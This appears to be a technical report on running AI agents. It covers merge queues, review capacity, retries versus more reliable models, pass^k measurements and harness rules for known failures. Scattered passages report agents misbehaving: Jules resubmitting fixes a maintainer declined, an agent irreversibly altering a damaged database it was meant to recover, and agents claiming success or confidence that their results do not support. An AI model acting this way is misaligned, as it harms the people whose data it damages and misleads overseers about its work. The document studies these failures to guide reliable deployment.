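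None of these accounts counts defects over time or compares the effort of later changes with that for similar code written by people. Such measurements could settle the dispute. The nearest figures are indirect. Unnoticed faults in shared code would show up as the kind of gap that *SpecBench* found between visible and hidden tests. Amplifying, which tracks agents' contributions on GitHub, examined 230 contributions accepted into established projects and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer. Those contributions could contain faults nobody has looked for, but the figure doesn't measure how many do. Willison (2026) agreed with Zechner that agents let code outgrow its owners' understanding, but doubted that writing the important parts by hand, as Zechner recommends, was the best remedy.

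### Merging, testing and the number of agents

The verifier should test the merged version, since two changes can each pass alone and fail together. Below a few merges an hour, the simplest safe method is a queue that combines each change with the current code, runs the tests, and accepts or rejects the change. If the tests take five minutes, the queue can handle 12 changes an hour. Testing ten changes at a time raises the limit to nearly 120. If 1% of changes are bad, about 90% of these batches pass, and the harness splits the failed ones to find the bad changes. If changes arrive too fast even for batching, the operator can let the working copy break for short periods, as Cursor did, but should release only from a separate branch that passes every test.

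A stricter rule suits code that many people depend on. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, the *mergedog* agent (2026) uses its language model to work only on code that a person has read. It takes over the tedious part of merging after a person has approved a change. When the automatic tests fail, it makes one labelled commit to fix them or, if the failure looks spurious, leaves the code alone. If the change is based on code more than a week old, the agent merges in the newer code and resolves conflicts.

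Each claim should cover one task, and the harness should release it when the agent's session ends, because Cursor's agents often failed to release their claims. The task record also has to include work that a person has declined. In *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, spf13 describes how Google's agent Jules finds a problem and submits a fix. If the maintainer doesn't merge it, Jules finds the same problem on its next visit and submits another fix, apparently because it has no memory of the first.

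Carlini added strict checks against breaking old features only near the end, and having them from the start would have saved effort. Agents can run a small sample of tests while they work, but the full suite, including tests that combine features, should run before a release. When several agents get stuck on one failure, the operator should split it, as Carlini did with GCC, or stop all but one of them. A regular job should look for duplicated code. Somebody also has to read the overall design early, because Lin's agents faithfully followed a poor one.

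A project can use more agents only until it runs out of separate tasks, merging capacity or review capacity. Review capacity usually runs out long before the others. Carlini's agents averaged about nine sessions a day each. If every session produced one change, a person who takes an hour to review a change would need about nine hours a day to keep up with one agent. Zechner advises generating no more code in a day than somebody can review, which for most teams means a handful of agents at most. An operator who wants dozens has to leave some changes unread, which is easier to justify for an internal tool than for a program that handles customers' money.

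Within that limit, the operator can add agents one or two at a time and count the changes that are still in the merged code and passing its tests a day later. Counting commits or lines of code doesn't work, because agents that overwrite each other's fixes produce plenty of both. If the count of surviving changes stops rising, the extra agents are only adding cost. The operator should repeat the trial before moving the whole group to a new model, and keep the old model available until the new one has finished some real work in the same harness.

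## Choosing between more attempts and a more reliable agent

Adding attempts or agents does not make any single run more reliable. Whether this matters depends on who has to deal with the failures. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of its runs at a task, and the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds is 99.99% (1 − 0.3^8), but the chance that all eight succeed is less than 6% (0.7^8).

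With a good verifier, retries can take advantage of the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Only a better agent raises the chance that every attempt succeeds, which matters most when every run reaches a customer. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs will succeed on all of eight runs 43% of the time.

### How consistent agents are

The measure pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. The agent can look up and change records, must follow the company's rules, and passes only if the database ends up in the right state. Researchers later found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, so agents could fail some of them without making a mistake.

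In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models on the other 26 airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web and working with files. Each model attempted every task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its consistency score is (2p − 1)^2. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that handles a refund correctly in three runs out of five scores 0.04.

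Accuracy climbed steadily from the models of early 2024 to those of May 2026, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. That score averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and how well the agents judged their own success. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which contains the study's latest results.

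That conclusion depends on the definition of reliability. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score, so weak agents can start with high scores and have little room to improve. In the tracker, the least accurate agent (16.7%) scores 0.80 for consistency and the most accurate (80.0%) scores 0.85. But since (2p − 1)^2 = 4p^2 − 4p + 1, the chance that two runs at the same task both succeed is about

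pass^2 ≈ (consistency + 4 × accuracy − 1) / 4

This gives roughly 12% for the first agent and 76% for the second, both slightly too high because each task had only five runs. By this measure, the more accurate agent is also far more reliable. An operator who sends every output to a customer should look at pass^k, which counts a task as solved only if all k attempts succeed.

The study also found that on τ-bench, most models' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating their successes from their failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. A company therefore can't rely on the agent to pass its doubtful cases to a person. Agents coped well with broken tools, but several did worse when the user reworded a request.

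Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Huang used the same runs to estimate the typical 77% rise in cost per completion. The table compares results for two of these agents with the simple formulas' predictions from the average success rate.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five: predicted | Measured | All five: predicted | Measured |
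|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 88% | 52.9% | 0.5% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 99% | 76.2% | 10% | 49.1% |

Both formulas are far off because tasks differ in difficulty. Retries therefore fix fewer failures than predicted, and repeated success is more common. The result of a first run can also help predict later ones. In *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, two of the agents succeeded in 70% of repeat runs on problems they had solved the first time, but in only 6% on problems they had first failed.

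One success is weaker evidence of reliability on hard tasks than on easy ones. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), which covers planning and optimization problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 18 of 32 easy tasks at least once in three runs, and solved 7 of them in all three. It solved 11 of 34 hard tasks at least once, but only 1 in all three.

Runs at the same task diverge early. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two attempts by the same model, at a temperature of zero, to add a feature to the web framework Django. The attempts were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then the model wrote in one that it would search for a piece of code, and in the other that it would check the project's source. The first attempt looked in a single file and failed, while the second looked through the whole directory and succeeded.

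Removing the randomness from the model's choices doesn't make an agent's results consistent. With DeepSWE-preview in one harness, setting the temperature to zero meant that runs typically first differed at the 56th token instead of the 5th, but the results still varied, partly because computers round numbers differently from run to run. The success rate also fell from 31% to 20%.

The newest models also vary from run to run. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents try to rebuild a circuit by experimenting on its pins. Scores from two runs at the same task differed by an average of 15 points for GPT-6 Astra and 16 for Claude Opus 5.5. When the agents had guidance about the circuit's function, the differences shrank to 11 and 7 points.

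### Ways to improve a single run

Switching to a stronger model is the simplest way to improve an agent, but having the same model reason more may not help. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that raising the reasoning effort left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The models it tested are now old, but an operator can easily repeat the comparison on a new one.

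Training can improve both an agent's first attempt and its use of feedback. The repair agent in *ExecCritic* (2026), built on an open Qwen model, fixed 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks before training and 68.3% after. Revisions guided by a second trained agent's tests raised this to 72.6%. With feedback from the benchmark's own tests instead, the agent reached 77.6%, so better tests added about as much as the revisions had.

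The harness matters too. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven harnesses on one software task and found that paying more didn't reliably reduce failures. Narrowing the job can also help. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, harnesses built for one benchmark were substantially more accurate than general-purpose ones, though usually more expensive.

Agents also waste steps finding out how their environment works. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) added a component that learned the environment's limits during machine-learning competitions and warned the agent about them. With these warnings, the agent fixed 72% of bugs on the first try, up from 41%, and needed an average of 0.4 steps to produce its first valid result, down from 6.8. An operator can get some of this benefit by listing the installed packages, time limits and required file formats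 for the agent.

Feedback after an error has a more mixed record. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small coding models up to eight tries at repairing their answers to 378 short Python tasks. The smallest model solved 68.8% of tasks when it was shown its failed program and the test results, 12 percentage points more than with a single attempt. But it solved 74.9%, with half as many tokens, when it started afresh each time. Telling the model only that its program was wrong worked exactly as well as showing it the test results.

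The cause seems to be copying. The models wrote a nearly identical program in 33–68% of retries when they could see the failed one, and in 2–14% when they couldn't. The damage was smaller in models whose first attempts were better, and at 7 billion parameters the methods roughly tied.

Stronger models make better use of errors. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), four newer models used 11–54% fewer tokens repairing their programs than making independent attempts, and the three stronger ones solved at least as many problems by repair. The form of the feedback matters too. On one set of tasks in *KernelGenBench* (2026), which tests code for AI chips, returning error messages in fixed rounds solved 24% of tasks, compared with 28% for independent attempts. Over the whole benchmark, Claude Code, which could investigate errors itself, solved 87%, 27 points more than the fixed rounds.

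Feedback can help an agent even when it doesn't correctly diagnose the failure. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) found that short guidance after a failure rescued about 15 percentage points more attempts than blind retries with the same number of tokens. Guidance written for a different kind of failure and a fixed template for the task both worked just as well. The agents apparently benefited from general advice about the task, which the operator could have given them before the first attempt.

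### Rules for known failures

An agent can also do the difficult part of a task and then lose the result. *FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a working server, confirmed that it answered, and finished. The server shut down when the agent's session ended, so the verifier found nothing running. Another agent altered the evidence it was supposed to recover by opening the only copy of a damaged database before backing it up.

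Agarwal and Jain wrote rules for failures like these and built them into the harness. Each rule checks the task description for certain phrases, then checks the agent's actions. For example, if the task requires a server to stay available and the agent tries to finish without having started the server in a separate session and tested it, the harness tells the agent to do both. A few rules instead block an action, such as opening a database before copying it. The final set for GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three models, had 11 rules covering eight kinds of failure.

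An interruption might help regardless of its content, so the main experiment included three controls. The first interrupted the agent at the same moments with generic advice to review its work. The second gave every agent a general instruction to verify its result, and the third gave every agent a general instruction to reconsider its solution. Terra made two attempts under each condition at 14 tasks that the rules covered and 16 that they didn't, for 300 attempts in total. These are the results on the 14 covered tasks.

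| Condition | Successful attempts out of 28 |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 11 |
| Generic advice at the same moments | 10 |
| Instruction to verify | 11 |
| Instruction to reconsider | 12 |
| Targeted rules | 17 |

The agent's behavior matched the rules in 22 of the 24 attempts that a program could classify, compared with 11 to 14 in the other conditions. This is good evidence that the content of the rules changed its behavior. The effect on success is less certain. In the planned comparison, success was 25 points higher with the rules than with the generic advice (95% interval 7 to 46), but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold in the main significance test. On the 16 other tasks, the rules were never triggered and success hardly changed.

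A second experiment covered 87 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line jobs, with two attempts per task. Each model had its own rules.

| Model | One attempt succeeds: without → with rules | Both succeed: without → with rules | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.8% → 63.2% | 50.6% → 54.0% | −5.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64.4% → 70.7% | 55.2% → 60.9% | +0.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3% → 80.5% | 64.4% → 73.6% | +47.7% |

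Each model's gain in single-attempt success could be due to chance, though all three improved. Sol's rules were broader and were triggered on 81 of the 87 tasks, compared with 15 for Terra's, which explains their cost. On the 14 tasks Terra's rules were written for, Terra with rules succeeded in 20 of 28 attempts for $7.19, while Sol without rules succeeded in 18 for $14.48. These success rates are too close to tell apart with so few tasks.

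These results also allow a rough comparison with retrying. Without rules, at least one of Sol's two attempts succeeded on 86.2% of tasks. If the harness made the second attempt only after a failure, and all attempts cost the same, retrying would cost about 25% more than a single attempt. With a perfect verifier, retrying would therefore complete more tasks than Sol's rules do, and cost less. For Terra, retrying would complete 73.6% of tasks for about 36% more, while the rules complete 70.7% at almost no extra cost. Unlike retrying, the rules also help when there is no verifier.

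The gains may be smaller than they appear. The main experiment used tasks from the same collection that had supplied the failures, so the rules may help less on new tasks. Agarwal and Jain tried 13 configurations for Terra before settling on one and didn't record how many hours this took. They also founded the company that makes the software for running the rules.

### Retries against more elaborate agents

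Another way to spend more on each task is to add planning, debate or criticism between agents. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared three elaborate coding agents with much simpler methods on the 164 HumanEval exercises. One simple method, which called GPT-4 up to five times and raised the temperature a little after each failed test, was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more than this method, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times as much. The exercises came with example tests and were easy by current standards. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether planning and reflection would help on harder work.

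Later comparisons mostly agree. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies of systems in which agents exchange messages. In the eight studies that compared such systems with repeated sampling or with a single agent on a similar budget, the systems scored about 4 points worse on average. In one of these studies, a debate among five agents got 71.5% of answers right, compared with 67.0% for a single run, but a simple vote among five answers got 74.7%.

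If every agent receives the same information, a discussion can't add any, although it can give the agents more time to think. When the agents hold different evidence, a discussion can add information, but only if they share the evidence and interpret it correctly.

A single agent also did about as well as a team of agents on tasks with many actions. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of planner, executor and critic, using the same number of model calls to improve the prompts of each. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team then succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain, and the team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. Improving the single agent's prompt had raised its success rate by almost 10 percentage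 points. All roles used one small model, so a team of stronger or more varied models might do better.

*GRACE* (2026) tested a system for answering questions about tables of data and found that extra agents and retries largely substitute for each other. One agent with a moderate number of retries came close to the best accuracy while using about 10% more tokens than a single attempt.

Some elaborate systems do outperform repeated attempts. *EvoMAS* (2026), which evolves teams of agents, beat a single agent with a similar token budget by 7.7 points on SWE-bench Verified when both used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Retries were a weak baseline there, though. In another test, rerunning the single agent until it had used more than twelve times the tokens solved no additional tasks, whereas five attempts raised coverage considerably for both agents in the table from Bjarnason and colleagues. *Where Autonomy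 Belongs* (2026) provides stronger evidence from EvoTrias, which improves programs step by step. One EvoTrias run used 36% of the combined tokens of four runs by a rival system and matched or beat the best of them, although its lead over the four runs wasn't statistically significant.

*PACE* gives a rule that an operator can apply to any such system. To show that its structure is worth having, the system has to beat simple retries that use at least as many tokens. If simple retries do as well with fewer tokens, the structure isn't worth adding.

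### Five questions

The choice depends on the task more than on the agent. The first two questions come first because either can rule out plain retrying.

1. **Is there a trustworthy check?** If a program can recognise a good output cheaply, more attempts are usually the easiest improvement. If not, each new attempt gives somebody another output to read, and the money is better spent on the single run. The fact that an agent has submitted something is no substitute. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a model that submitted work in every trial, although only 44% of it was right.
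2. **Is a failure reversible?** If it isn't, the harness should hold the final action back until a draft has passed. The operator then has to judge the system by how many accepted drafts are wrong.
3. **Are the failures independent?** The most useful figure is the success rate of second attempts after a first failure. If it is close to the rate for first attempts, retry. If it is close to zero, as in *Unsatz*, change the model, the information or the task, because another identical attempt will probably fail too.
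4. **Can the user wait?** If so, retry one attempt at a time. If not, run a few attempts in parallel and accept the extra cost, or use an agent that is good enough the first time.
5. **Is the remaining failure rate worth its price?** Compare the marginal cost of another attempt with the cost of a better agent and of a person who handles whatever is left. Attempts cost money on every task, while a new rule or tool costs most of its money once. Suppose a rule takes $1,000 of an engineer's time and prevents failures worth $50 each on 5% of tasks. It saves $2.50 per task and pays for itself after 400 tasks.

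### A code fix, a refund and a research report

The login bug is a good case for retrying. Tests can check a patch within minutes, a bad patch stays in its container, and the site's owner can probably wait an hour. The main weakness is that the attempts aren't independent, since retries go mostly to the bugs that the agent finds hard. But in the GPT-5 runs that Huang analysed, going from one attempt to four cost about $4.97 per additional fix, much less than an hour of a developer's time. A stronger model that fixed as many bugs on the first attempt would be a better choice if it cost less per bug than the four attempts together. If the same avoidable mistake recurs in the logs, a rule against it will help every later attempt.

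Handling customer refunds calls for a more reliable agent rather than more attempts. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. They also note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as a person's assistant but unacceptable when working on its own.

Retrying can save staff time without reducing the number of errors that reach customers. Suppose an agent proposes the right refund 90% of the time, and a program that checks each proposal against the order record rejects 80% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, 20 wrong refunds get through and 80 go to staff. If the harness retries each rejected proposal once, and the retries are just as accurate, staff see only about six cases, but the number of wrong refunds rises to about 22. Raising the agent's accuracy to 97% cuts the wrong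 refunds to about six.

The company should therefore make each run more reliable first, with a stronger model, a narrow set of permitted actions and exact rules about amounts. It can also run the agent twice and send the case to a person if the two proposals differ. Comparing the runs catches some of the remaining errors, but not those that both runs share. It can also help prevent customers with identical claims from getting different answers.

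A research report falls between the two. An unused bad draft harms nobody, and the reader can usually wait overnight. But no program can tell whether the report has covered its subject, and several agents that search the same sources will probably miss the same things. If an expert needs an hour to judge each draft, three drafts take three hours of the expert's time, which may cost far more than running the agents.

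A model could choose between the drafts, but the evidence that this works is weak. In *AgentIdeaBench* (2026), the best of three independent research proposals scored 6.10, compared with 5.55 for a more elaborate system that used the same amount of computing. The same critic chose the best proposal and supplied the scores, so the result may partly reflect its biases.

For most reports, the operator should pay for one careful run by a strong model and have a person approve the outline before the agent writes anything. Retries are still useful for the parts a program can check. The harness can test whether each cited page exists and contains the figure attributed to it, and send only the failed claims to a fresh agent.
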